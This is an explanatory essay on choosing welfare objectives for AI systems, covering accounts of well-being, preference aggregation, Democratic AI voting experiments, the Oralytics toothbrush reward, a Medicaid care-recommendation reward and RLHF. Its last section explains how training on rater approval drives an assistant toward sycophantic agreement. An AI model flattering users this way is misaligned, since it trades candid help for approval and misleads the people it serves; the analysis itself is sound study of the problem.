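Suppose a coaching system has to choose how a 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure spends ten free hours a week. In the home plan, she watches television series she loves and phones her sister. In the walking plan, she spends six hours on walks she dislikes with a local group and four hours with them in a café, which she enjoys more than television. All the scores below are invented.

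| Account | How it is scored | Home plan | Walking plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Each hour from −5 to +5 | 10 × 3 = **30** | 6 × (−1) + 4 × 5 = **14** |
| Desires | Quiet evenings 5, keeping up with her grandchildren 4, avoiding a second tablet 3 | **5** | 4 + 3 = **7** |
| List | Health, friendship and autonomy, each from 0 to 10 | 3 + 4 + 9 = **16** | 7 + 6 + 5 = **18** |

The home plan scores higher on pleasure, and the walking plan scores higher on the other two. The third result depends on how the items on the list are weighted, and no list has agreed weights. If autonomy counts double, the home plan wins by 25 to 23.

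The first result depends on looking at a single week. The home plan is ahead by 16 points a week, or 832 a year. If the walking eventually gave her an extra year of life, with 16 waking hours a day at an average pleasure of +1, she would gain 5,840 points, about what she would lose in seven years of walking. So a hedonist needs to know the medical facts before choosing. A better algorithm could predict those facts more accurately, but that wouldn't settle whether her doctor should count pleasure or desires.

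### What choices show

Economists mostly avoid this debate by looking at what people choose. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes the usual method, which assumes that people choose whatever gives them the most utility and also uses utility to measure how well off they are. If someone is indifferent between two apples and 3 euros, the apples are worth 3 euros to her. A learning system can use this method very easily, because every purchase, click and ignored prompt is a choice.

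But people also choose by mistake, from habit or under pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations.

Habit alone can make choices nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an employer offers two pension plans, each better for half the staff, and plan A is already ticked on the form. Eight in ten people leave the form as it is, and the rest pick the plan that suits them better. Then 90 per cent end up in plan A, though it is the better plan for only 56 per cent of them. A system that treated choices as welfare would wrongly conclude that plan A was best for nearly everyone. The choices of the few who switched are much better evidence, because all of them are better off with plan B.

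People can also adapt to bad conditions. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. A man with chronic pain who gave up on going out years ago will turn down every suggested outing. A system that learns from his refusals will stop suggesting outings, even if a new treatment means he could now enjoy them. A system can also change the preferences it learns from, which makes them even weaker evidence of what is good for people.

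One remedy is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew the facts and were free of obvious bias. This would fix the pension example. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide what counts as full information and which influences count as distortions, and the preferences themselves don't settle that. Designers also can't observe what a perfectly informed person would choose, so they have to guess, and their guesses may well match their own views.

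Another remedy, Sen's own, is to look at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. A man who is fasting may eat as little as a man who is starving, but he could have a meal if he wanted one. For walking, the relevant capabilities might include a safe route, a sound knee and some free time. This approach handles adaptation well, because the man in pain lacks a capability whether or not he still minds. John Rawls suggested a similar but simpler approach, a fixed list of "primary goods" that includes health, rights, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Both approaches describe what people could do, so they can miss the misery of someone who has every option and uses none. Someone also has to choose which capabilities or goods matter most.

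Edelman and colleagues favour what they call thick models of value, which record why a person wants something and are meant to separate her values from her impulses. Their main example is an interview method in which people consider how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interviewers ask what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, and get answers such as whether the reply is kind or supportive. Asking for preferences would instead split people into two camps, and asking for principles would produce slogans.

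This could help the coaching system. If the system learned that the woman cares about fitness because she wants to keep up with her grandchildren, it could suggest taking them swimming, which might be better than either plan. But it couldn't tell from her reasons alone how much pleasure she should give up for fitness, and two people who value compassion may give the girl opposite advice. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

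### Measures that a system can use

Whatever account people prefer, a learning system needs something to measure. These four measures are all in common use.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | People rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | Brief pleasures and pains, and harms that people have got used to or don't know about |
| Momentary mood | People report how they feel several times a day | Anything that matters to them but that they don't feel at the time |
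| Quality-adjusted life years | Researchers multiply years of life by a score for health | Friendship, freedom and money, except where they affect health |
| Clinical outcomes | Tests and medical records | How the treatment and its results affect daily life |

Momentary mood fits hedonism best, but life satisfaction is harder to place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists who study contentment with life seem to assume some form of hedonism. In a working paper, the Happier Lives Institute instead treats life satisfaction as a form of desire theory, because people who rate their lives are judging whether they have what they want overall. The classification affects how to read a survey. If a novelist who is miserable at her desk but proud of her books rates her life 9 out of 10, her rating is correct on a desire theory.

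The measures also differ in how quickly they change. A walk can change someone's mood within an hour but will hardly ever change how she rates her whole life. Since a learning system needs quick feedback, its designers will be tempted to use mood for that reason alone.

Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, combine length of life with health. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes them as a rough measure of health that often serves as an indicator of welfare. A treatment can improve clinical outcomes and still reduce QALYs. Suppose a man can expect 20 more years at a health score of 0.90, which makes 18 QALYs. A tablet would lower his blood pressure and add 0.3 years to his life on average, but it would also make him tired, reducing his score to 0.88. With the tablet he would get 20.3 × 0.88, or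 about 17.9 QALYs, slightly fewer than without it.

If the tablet lowered his score only to 0.89, he would benefit slightly overall. A difference of a hundredth of a point therefore determines whether the tablet is worth taking, and no questionnaire can measure one man's tiredness that precisely. The score also depends on who rates the condition. People who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than healthy people imagine, which may be because they know it better or because they have adapted to it.

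### Adding up different people's welfare

When a system serves many people, someone must decide how to combine their gains and losses. Economists do this with a social welfare function. In Kasy's notation, each person *i* has a level of welfare *V*ᵢ, and the function *F*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) combines these levels into one number. A policy that raises *F* counts as an improvement. A person's welfare weight is how much *F* rises per unit of a small increase in her welfare. For small changes, the total change in *F* is roughly the sum of each person's gain or loss multiplied by her weight.

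Suppose two people have incomes of €10,000 and €40,000. A council's system can give either €10,000 to the poorer person or, because of a quirk in the programme, €12,000 to the richer one.

| | Incomes | Total | Sum of logarithms | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 to the poorer person | 20 and 40 | 60 | 6.68 | 20 |
| Give 12 to the richer person | 10 and 52 | 62 | 6.25 | 10 |

A system that maximises total income helps the richer person, while one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of income helps the poorer person, because logarithms measure proportional gains. An extra 10 doubles the poorer person's income, but an extra 12 raises the richer person's by only 30 per cent. The two choices would be equal if the richer person received 40, which would also double his income. The first extra euro gets four times as much weight if it goes to the poorer person. Under the rule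 associated with Rawls, shown in the last column, only the position of the worst-off person counts, so the system would choose the poorer person however much the richer one stood to gain.

There are two reasons for using logarithms. The first is the factual claim that an extra euro probably does more for someone who has little. A utilitarian, who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, can accept logarithms for that reason. The second is the moral claim that helping the worse off matters more, even when the gain in welfare is the same. Evidence about how money affects people's lives is relevant only to the first claim. We also can't compare welfare between people by observing their choices. A woman's choices can show that she prefers 3 euros to one apple, but not whether 3 euros do more for her than for her neighbour.

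Decisions about whom to help imply weights on people's welfare, even when nobody has chosen those weights. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) describe a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Suppose the school can help only one of two students, and the help would raise the first student's chance of passing from 50 to 80 per cent and the second's from 20 to 45. A school that wants as many passes as possible will help the first student, who gains 30 percentage points rather than 25. If it helps the second, it is treating her pass as worth at least 1.2 times as much (30/25). Kasy suggests inferring the weights behind a whole society's policies in the same way, to see whose interests they really serve.

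Someone first has to decide whose welfare counts, and any group left out gets a weight of zero. Kasy lists some of the candidates: citizens, everyone living in a country, foreigners, future generations and animals.

### The operator and everyone else

Most systems today work for whoever runs them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if its goals match its operator's, whatever it does to others, and socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. This is a failure of direct alignment if Mark is dismayed when he finds out, but only of social alignment if he doesn't care.

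Economists call the harm in the second case an externality, an effect on people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated for it. Externalities can arise even when a system acts in its user's interest. Suppose an assistant gets its user a hospital appointment five days sooner by pushing ten other patients back a day each, a total of ten days lost. That may be right if the user is seriously ill and the others aren't, but an assistant that counts only its user's days will do it either way.

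When an insurer offers its members a walking app, the insurer is the operator. If the app reduced the insurer's claims by discouraging members from seeing a doctor, it would be directly aligned but bad for the members it was supposed to help.

A generous operator would reduce the problem but not solve it. As Korinek and Balwit point out, an altruist who is wrong about what society wants, and whom nobody can correct, is in effect a dictator. They think social alignment usually needs outside pressure from laws, markets and social norms. Kasy argues that companies will put profit first, so the people affected by automated decisions should have democratic control over the goals, the data and the computers.

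### Letting people vote on the goal

Voting can't always replace choosing welfare weights, because majorities can contradict themselves, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Suppose three residents are deciding whether a town should pay for a clinic, a park or a bus route. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers the park, then the bus, then the clinic, and the third prefers the bus, then the clinic, then the park. The clinic beats the park by two votes to one, the park beats the bus by the same margin, and so does the bus against the clinic. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few modest conditions, unless it lets one person dictate the result. Methods that also compare how much different people gain can avoid this result, but people's choices don't provide those comparisons.

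Two-way votes avoid the cycle, and Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, used them to train an AI system. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players.

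The researchers compared their system with three rules from political philosophy. The table applies them to a round in which the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 4 each and put in all 4. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
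| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule had a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who put in a coin got only 0.4 of it back, so people let others pay and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but kept the gap between rich and poor. The liberal egalitarian rule rewarded poorer players for giving what they could, but the richer player in this example put in 5 coins and got back 3.9. In the experiments, poorer players learned to give more under this rule, but richer players did not.

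To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games. A reinforcement learning system then tried different ways of dividing the fund among these simulated players, and its reward was the number of votes each way was expected to win from them. Finally, new groups of people played under two rules and voted on which one to play again.

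The system's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It won 66 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, there was no reliable difference between it and the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

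The researchers also trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When the starting amounts were unequal, this system paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 per cent of people preferred the first system. So the system people preferred didn't simply favour the majority. But the richer player was safe because the others needed her coins, and a minority with nothing to withhold wouldn't have that protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a tyranny of the majority, and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities.

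The vote didn't get rid of welfare weights either. In the pilot games, a player's payout divided by her starting coins best predicted her vote, so the simulated players voted on that basis. One more coin adds 0.5 to this ratio for a player who started with 2 coins and 0.1 for one who started with 10. This gave the system a strong incentive to favour poorer players, which came from how people had voted and how the researchers had modelled their votes.

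Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected to the name "Democratic AI". In their view, the project combined experimental economics with machine learning, and finding the most popular policy is only a small part of democracy. Democracies also need leaders who make strategic decisions, organisations that represent particular groups, and debate, in which people may change their minds. A system that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for such debate. The criticism of the name is fair, and it also matters in practice, because the players voted on a rule they had experienced but had not discussed or heard any reasons for. Koster and colleagues had presented the work as a research method, not as a plan for "AI government".

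The group has since trained a system to maximise the total amount that players took home. In the game used in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), players kept some of what they received from a shared pool and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent. The system learned to cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to make them a generous offer to encourage them to start giving again. Players earned about 150 per cent more than under the best of the simple rules, which paid people in proportion to what they had just returned, and the earnings were more equal.

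The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the system. It paid people in proportion to their contributions until the pool was nearly full, then shared equally. In a later test, a retrained version of the system earned people more than this rule did, but less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they thought was fairer and easier to understand. However, the researchers had explained the rule to them and had told them only that the system aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so players may have preferred the rule partly because it was explained.

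In their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) concede much of what Sætra and colleagues said. They write that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, and that such systems aren't ready for real decisions about wealth or public health. They also warn that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to manipulate it. They hope that AI can help people deliberate in ordinary language, and some of the same researchers have worked on a system for this. An article in Communications of the ACM repeats the earlier complaint about that system, arguing that technology alone can't optimise deliberation.

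### Is there a neutral objective?

People who have thought carefully about welfare still disagree about the experience machine, the right list of goods and how much priority the poor should have. More data won't settle these questions. Some critics conclude that designers who give a machine any objective are taking a side in a moral dispute and imposing it on everyone else.

The first half of this claim is hard to deny. Rosenfeld and Xu show that even plain accuracy is not a neutral goal. Choosing the medical model with the best average accuracy assumes that a correct answer is equally valuable to every patient, and that model may do badly for a small group. Edelman and colleagues say that their models impose no particular vision of the good life, but their interview method leaves out anything that is merely a means to something else, and they give getting rich as an example. The method would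 therefore exclude the value of someone who sincerely thinks wealth is worth having for its own sake. Koster and colleagues hoped to spare researchers from having to choose an objective, but they still chose majority rule and recruited all their voters online in Britain and the United States.

Some objectives may still be better than others. Korinek and Balwit observe that people who disagree about many choices still agree about some. Nearly everyone may prefer A to both B and C while disagreeing about whether B is better than C, and a system can follow the part of the ranking they share. Saving lives is one such shared preference, and human rights express the same idea formally. But shared preferences help least with contested choices, where a system most needs guidance. Nearly everyone agrees that a hospital should save lives, but people disagree about which of two patients should get its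 only bed. Agreement also tends to shrink as the group grows, so a village may be able to settle a question that a country can't.

Another reply is to let each beneficiary choose. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide for themselves what a system should pursue, including the option of a system that simply follows instructions. They distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that experts impose on them. Individual choice works well for a coaching app, but less well when someone's wishes have adapted to bad conditions, because she may choose a goal that keeps her there. It also can't settle how to divide a council's budget, since the residents have to share one answer.

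The critics' argument also applies to the people who make these decisions now. Council officers who award grants and doctors with full waiting rooms favour some people over others, usually without writing down the weights they use. Designers who have to put numbers on the weights at least give others something to dispute. However, different officers judge slightly differently, while a single system may apply the same contested judgement to everybody, so an applicant who disagrees with it can't hope for a more sympathetic officer.

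A designer can also score each option under several accounts of welfare, let the system act where they agree, and refer other decisions to a person. The coaching system could remind the woman to take her tablets if all three accounts favoured that, and ask her about the walking group. This limits the influence of any one theory, but it also favours leaving things as they are, because the more accounts the designer includes, the less often they will all agree. That is reasonable when the decision is about how the woman spends her evenings, but a family waiting for a grant could go without while the question goes back to an official.

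## Writing the goal by hand as a reward

Once a team has decided what it wants for people, it can write the goal as a formula and use the result as a learning system's reward. The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, have published their formula, the reasons for most of its numbers and some of their doubts about it. The app works with an electric toothbrush that records how long and how hard a person brushes. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, such as a motivational message.

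### From healthy teeth to seconds

The aim is to prevent dental disease, but decay develops slowly and each person in the trial used the app for only ten weeks. The team needed something it could measure at every session. Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes, twice a day, so Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, chose a score they call brushing quality:

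*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

*B* is the number of seconds brushed, and *P* is the number of those seconds with too much pressure. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Subtracting *P* means that a second of brushing too hard adds nothing to the score.

The cap of 180 is meant to avoid rewarding over-brushing. Without it, the algorithm could raise its total by getting a keen brusher to go from four minutes to five. But the cap is a minute above the recommended time, so the third minute earns as much as the first. The cap also hides some hard brushing, because someone who brushes for four minutes and presses too hard for one of them still gets the full 180.

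The algorithm's designers judge it by the total of these scores. Brushing for 180 seconds in the morning and skipping the evening therefore counts the same as brushing for 90 seconds twice, although dentists want people to brush twice a day. The difference matters because missed sessions were the main problem in the app's first trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people scored zero in 48 per cent of sessions and averaged 131 in the rest. A prompt can add two minutes if it gets someone to brush when she would have forgotten, but may add only a few seconds if she was already about to brush.

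### Charging for prompts

The team assumed that a prompt never makes the next session worse. If so, a plain bandit algorithm rewarded with *Q* alone would send too many prompts, because it doesn't account for people tiring of them and would favour sending one even for an expected gain of two seconds.

A more ambitious algorithm would also learn how each prompt affects later sessions. It would send one only if

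E[*Q* | prompt] − E[*Q* | no prompt] > *η*

The left side is the expected gain in the next session. On the right, *η* (eta) is the later brushing that a prompt now would cost, because the person would respond less to future prompts. A plain bandit algorithm in effect sets *η* to zero. The HeartSteps team had its algorithm estimate a similar quantity, but the Oralytics team doubted that 140 noisy decisions per person were enough to learn how people change. It therefore wrote a guess at *η* into the reward:

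*R* = *Q* − *C*

The cost *C* is zero when the app sends nothing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the version that went into the trial, in which a prompt can incur two penalties:

- 80 points if the person's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 seconds and her recent prompt rate is above 0.5
- 40 points if her recent prompt rate is above 0.8, however well she brushes

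"Recent" means the last 14 decisions, or one week, so the rates of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to roughly 7 and 11 prompts a week. The latest decision gets about 11 per cent of the weight and the oldest about 4 per cent. The limit is lower for good brushers because the team believes they tire of prompts sooner.

Researchers call *R* a surrogate reward, because the algorithm learns from it in place of the quantity that its designers want to maximise. Some researchers call *Q* grounded, meaning that it depends on measured consequences and not on anyone's judgement of the action beforehand. The penalty isn't grounded, since the app never measures whether a prompt annoyed anyone. The team still judged the algorithm by total *Q*, so annoyance mattered only if it led to less brushing, and someone who hated the prompts but kept brushing well would look like a success.

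### The reward for one session

If the woman who scored 110 has a recent brushing average of 120 seconds and a recent prompt rate of 0.6, only the first penalty applies, because her average is above 111 and her prompt rate is above 0.5 but below 0.8. The reward is then 110 if the app sent no prompt and 110 − 80 = 30 if it did. The table shows the reward for the same session with different recent histories.

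| Recent brushing | Recent prompt rate | Reward without a prompt | Reward with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 0.4 | 110 | 110 |
| 120 seconds | 0.6 | 110 | 30 |
| 120 seconds | 0.85 | 110 | −10 |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 | 110 | 110 |
| 90 seconds | 0.85 | 110 | 70 |

In the second row, a prompt has to add more than 80 seconds to be worth sending. If she would score 110 anyway, a prompt can add at most 70 before she reaches the cap, so the penalty effectively bans prompts. A prompt might add more than 80 on an evening when she would otherwise forget altogether, but the algorithm cannot identify such evenings.

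The deployed algorithm doesn't apply this ban strictly. Trella and colleagues kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, partly so that they could analyse the data afterwards. She would therefore still get a prompt at about one in five decisions or more. The algorithm also has to learn about the penalties from its rewards, using a linear model that all participants share. Because a linear model can't reproduce a sudden jump at 111 seconds, penalties for prompting good brushers too often will also lower its estimates for people somewhat below the thresholds, who were supposed to be exempt.

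### Choosing the penalties in simulation

Trella and colleagues couldn't test dozens of penalties on real patients, so for the 2022 paper they built models of 13 people from an earlier brushing study and drew 72 simulated participants from them. They tried values from 0 to 180 for each penalty and ran each combination 100 times. They compared average brushing, and brushing at the 25th percentile to see how the worse brushers fared. Using no penalties gave the worst result in all six comparisons.

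This evidence is weaker than it seems. Nobody in the earlier study had received prompts, so the team had to assume how people would respond to them. It assumed that a simulated person became less responsive for at least a week once her brushing and prompts crossed the same thresholds that the penalties used (111, 0.5 and 0.8). The simulations therefore show that penalties help if the team is right about when people tire of prompts, but they don't test that assumption.

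The team originally planned to set both penalties at 100. Then, in a pilot with nine people, those who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the pilot data also suggested that prompts could make the next session worse. Trella and colleagues call this result "nonsensical", and it made them trust the first finding less. They compromised on 80 and 40, which still did well in new simulations with 12 different sets of assumptions.

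Nine people are too few to settle either question, and the team was probably right not to rely on them. But the team had built its simulations so that a prompt could never reduce brushing in the next session, so they could not have shown whether some people respond to nagging by skipping a session.

In the new simulations, average brushing quality varied by only about one to three seconds per session across the whole range of penalties, from 0 to 180. If the assumptions are roughly right, a moderate error in the penalties would therefore reduce brushing only slightly. The small variation also means that the team could have chosen a higher penalty, and sent fewer prompts, with almost no loss in brushing quality, its own target.

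### What happened in the trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. An engineering error made seven patients' data unusable, leaving 72 people with 140 decisions each, or 10,080 in all. Everyone received the app, so without a control group the trial could not show whether Oralytics as a whole improved brushing. The random choices make it possible to estimate the prompts' effect, but Trella and colleagues leave that to a separate analysis and examine whether the algorithm learned.

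The algorithm's estimates would have drifted somewhat by chance. To allow for this, the team picked 16 situations and, for each one, simulated the trial 500 times with prompts making no difference in that situation. If the real estimates moved well beyond the simulated ones, the algorithm had probably learned something.

It learned that evening prompts were worth sending to people who had recently averaged only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that morning prompts were not worth sending to people who averaged about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the estimated benefit rose steadily through the trial, which looked like learning, but the simulations often produced the same rise by chance.

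These estimates concern the reward after penalties, so a finding that prompts weren't worth sending to good brushers may partly reflect the penalties the designers chose, as well as how people behaved. But the penalties can't have applied very often. At three-quarters of decisions, recent brushing was about 100 seconds or less, so the 80-point penalty could have applied at no more than a quarter of them. Recent prompt rates were also mostly at or below 45 per cent. The penalties may have kept those rates low, but the algorithm sent prompts sparingly anyway, doing so only about a third of the time when it predicted no effect.

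The software also failed several times. US rules for publicly funded trials require teams to register the intervention in advance, which discourages improvised repairs, so the team had prepared three fallback procedures:

1. If a phone couldn't get new instructions, it used the last schedule it had saved. Each morning the server drew up a schedule covering the next 70 days, using current data for that day and partly guessed data for the following two weeks. After that, it chose at random, with a 50 per cent chance of a prompt.
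2. If the server couldn't draw up a proper schedule, it chose every prompt at random with a 50 per cent chance.
3. If data were missing or garbled, the server stored what it had but did not learn from it.

The team needed all three fallbacks. The algorithm's server went down in November and again in January, leaving 23 people and then 24 on saved schedules for about two days each time. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an early fault that the fallbacks didn't cover. Another part of the system didn't wait long enough to collect the schedules and sent some phones blank ones. Staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled, and the team fixed the fault the next business day.

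The fallbacks also don't depend on the reward. Someone who stopped opening the app would, after two weeks, get prompts at half of all decisions, more than most participants were getting. She may well have stopped because she was tired of the prompts. This should have been rare, because staff were supposed to text people who hadn't opened the app for five days, and to phone them if that didn't work.

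The team planned a second, randomised phase for spring 2025, but the trial that appears to be this phase started later. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 230 participants and a start in November 2025. A later copy, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, gives a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027, so there are no results yet. According to Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial compares the coaching with ordinary instruction in oral hygiene. It will test the coaching as a whole, so even a clear success would not show that the penalties were the right size.

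### The judgements in the formula

Scientists on the project made every choice in the formula, basing some on data and others mainly on opinion. They could reasonably have made each choice differently.

| Choice | Who made it, and on what basis | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A second of hard brushing scores zero | The designers and health scientists, from dental advice | Subtract it twice, so that hard brushing counts as harm |
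| Scores stop at 180 | The same group, to discourage over-brushing | Stop at 120, the recommended time |
| Good brushing means more than 111 seconds | The scientific team, from the median in an earlier study of 32 people | Compare each person with her own past |
| Too many prompts means a rate above 0.5 or 0.8 | The scientific team, from its beliefs about annoyance | Ask people how many they want |
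| The penalties are 80 and 40 | The designers, from simulations and a pilot | Keep the original 100 and 100 |

The first penalty applies only to good brushers, so it also tends to shift prompts towards people who brush less. Many people would approve of that, but in the total being maximised, an extra second of brushing counts the same whoever does it.

The formula leaves out how evenly people brush. Someone who brushes only her front teeth for two minutes scores 120, the same as someone who brushes all her teeth for two minutes. Trella and colleagues considered including a measure of evenness, but the brush recorded it in only about 82 per cent of sessions, because the user had to stand close enough to the docking station. The app does show users how evenly they have brushed, so some may have been trying to improve something the reward didn't count. If a person brushes twice between two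 decisions, only the first session counts. The reward also doesn't include the condition of anyone's teeth or gums.

The reward also leaves out what users think of the prompts. *Developing Message Strategies to Engage Racial and Ethnic Minority Groups* describes how the team used participatory design to involve people outside the project in writing the messages. But according to the papers on the reward, the scientific team alone set its thresholds. Patients could easily say whether 11 prompts a week is too many, even though they may have no opinion about whether a weighted average should be 0.7 or 0.8.

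Anyone who reads the formula can at least see that, for a good brusher who had already been prompted heavily, the team required another prompt to gain more than 80 seconds, and can argue for a different number. This is easier because the penalty and the target are both in seconds.

### A reward with several terms

Trade-offs are harder to see when a reward combines things that have no common unit. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) trained an algorithm on the records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington State who had Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and were in programmes for patients with complex needs. At each step, the algorithm recommends one of nine actions for a care team, including help with a chronic illness, mental health, drug or alcohol use, food or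 housing. It can also recommend watching and waiting.

Its reward has five parts:

- a penalty for each emergency visit or hospital stay
- credit for any fall in the patient's calculated risk score
- a bonus for avoiding emergency and hospital care, which depends on how high the patient's risk was beforehand
- a bonus for choosing an action that matches the patient's main type of risk
- penalties for unsafe choices

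An avoided hospital stay can count three times here, because the algorithm doesn't incur the first penalty, gets the bonus for prevention and probably gains from a lower risk score. The matching bonus, like the Oralytics penalty, isn't grounded, because the algorithm gets it for choosing what the designers consider appropriate, whether or not the patient benefits.

The relative size of these terms can change the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward subtracts 100 points for a hospital stay. A patient's main recorded problem is diabetes, but her damp flat keeps making her breathing worse. Help with housing would cut her chance of a hospital stay by 6 percentage points, and help with diabetes would cut it by 4, so housing is worth 6 points and diabetes support 4. But diabetes support also earns the matching bonus, and any bonus above 2 points would make the algorithm choose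 it, even though it prevents fewer hospital stays. The article's main text describes the terms but doesn't give their weights, although Basu and colleagues have published their code.

The designers also blocked some actions when a patient's condition made them unsafe or inappropriate. This is safer than relying on a penalty, because a system can still choose a penalized action if it expects a large enough gain. However, blocking works only for dangers that the designers have thought of and that appear in the patient's records.

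Basu and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm would have reduced the share of patients needing emergency or hospital care from 58 to 46 per cent, though the plausible reduction ranges from 2 to 22 percentage points. The estimate also depends on a model of how patients would have responded, since the care teams had not followed the algorithm's advice.

The recommendations differed sharply from what the care teams had done:

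| Type of help | Care teams | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | 36% | 54% |
| Drug or alcohol use | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health | 34% | 4% |
| Housing | 10% | 3% |
| Food | 9% | 1% |

Basu and colleagues deny that the algorithm undervalues mental health care. They reviewed cases where its recommendation differed from the care team's and found that it often recommended help with drug or alcohol use that seemed to be causing the patient's anxiety or depression. Drug or alcohol use may well be the cause for many patients, and the care teams had almost never offered help with it. The reviewers also praised the algorithm for identifying when bad housing made breathing problems worse, though it recommended housing help less than a third as often as the care teams did.

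The reward is another possible explanation. Apart from the matching bonus, it credits food, housing or therapy only if they lower a patient's risk score or keep her out of hospital. If a patient now eats properly and feels less depressed but goes to the emergency department as often as before, the reward increases little or not at all. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on emergency and hospital care may miss patients' satisfaction and quality of life. A team that cared about those for their own sake could add them to the reward, but it would have to measure them regularly and decide how much weight to give them relative to hospital visits.

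## Taking the goal from users' approval or from written principles

A toothbrush can count seconds of brushing, but no instrument can tell whether a chat assistant gave a good reply to someone thinking of leaving her husband. The companies that make these assistants therefore ask people to judge replies and train the assistant to produce the kind people like, rather than writing the whole reward by hand. They also write principles to cover what those preferences leave out.

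### How training on approval works

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. Its developers usually show it examples of good replies and then train it on people's approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one.
2. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every reply a score.
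3. The assistant writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

This reward isn't grounded, because people judge the reply before anyone has acted on it. It works well for requests such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, where the person can see at once whether the answer is right, but less well for personal advice.

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was in the right. One possible reply agrees with her, and the other suggests that her sister had a point. The candid reply would do her more good, but 55 per cent of raters prefer the agreeable one. In the usual reward model, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

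*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r* is a reply's score. To predict 55 per cent, the model has to score the agreeable reply about 0.2 higher. An assistant that simply maximised its score would then agree every time, because 0.2 is more than nothing. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β). The table assumes that the assistant agreed half the time before this training.

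| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the assistant agrees afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is general. Asking more raters wouldn't help, because they share the leaning, and a million more comparisons would only measure it more precisely. A stronger penalty would help with the quarrel, but it would also keep the assistant from learning the many things raters are right about.

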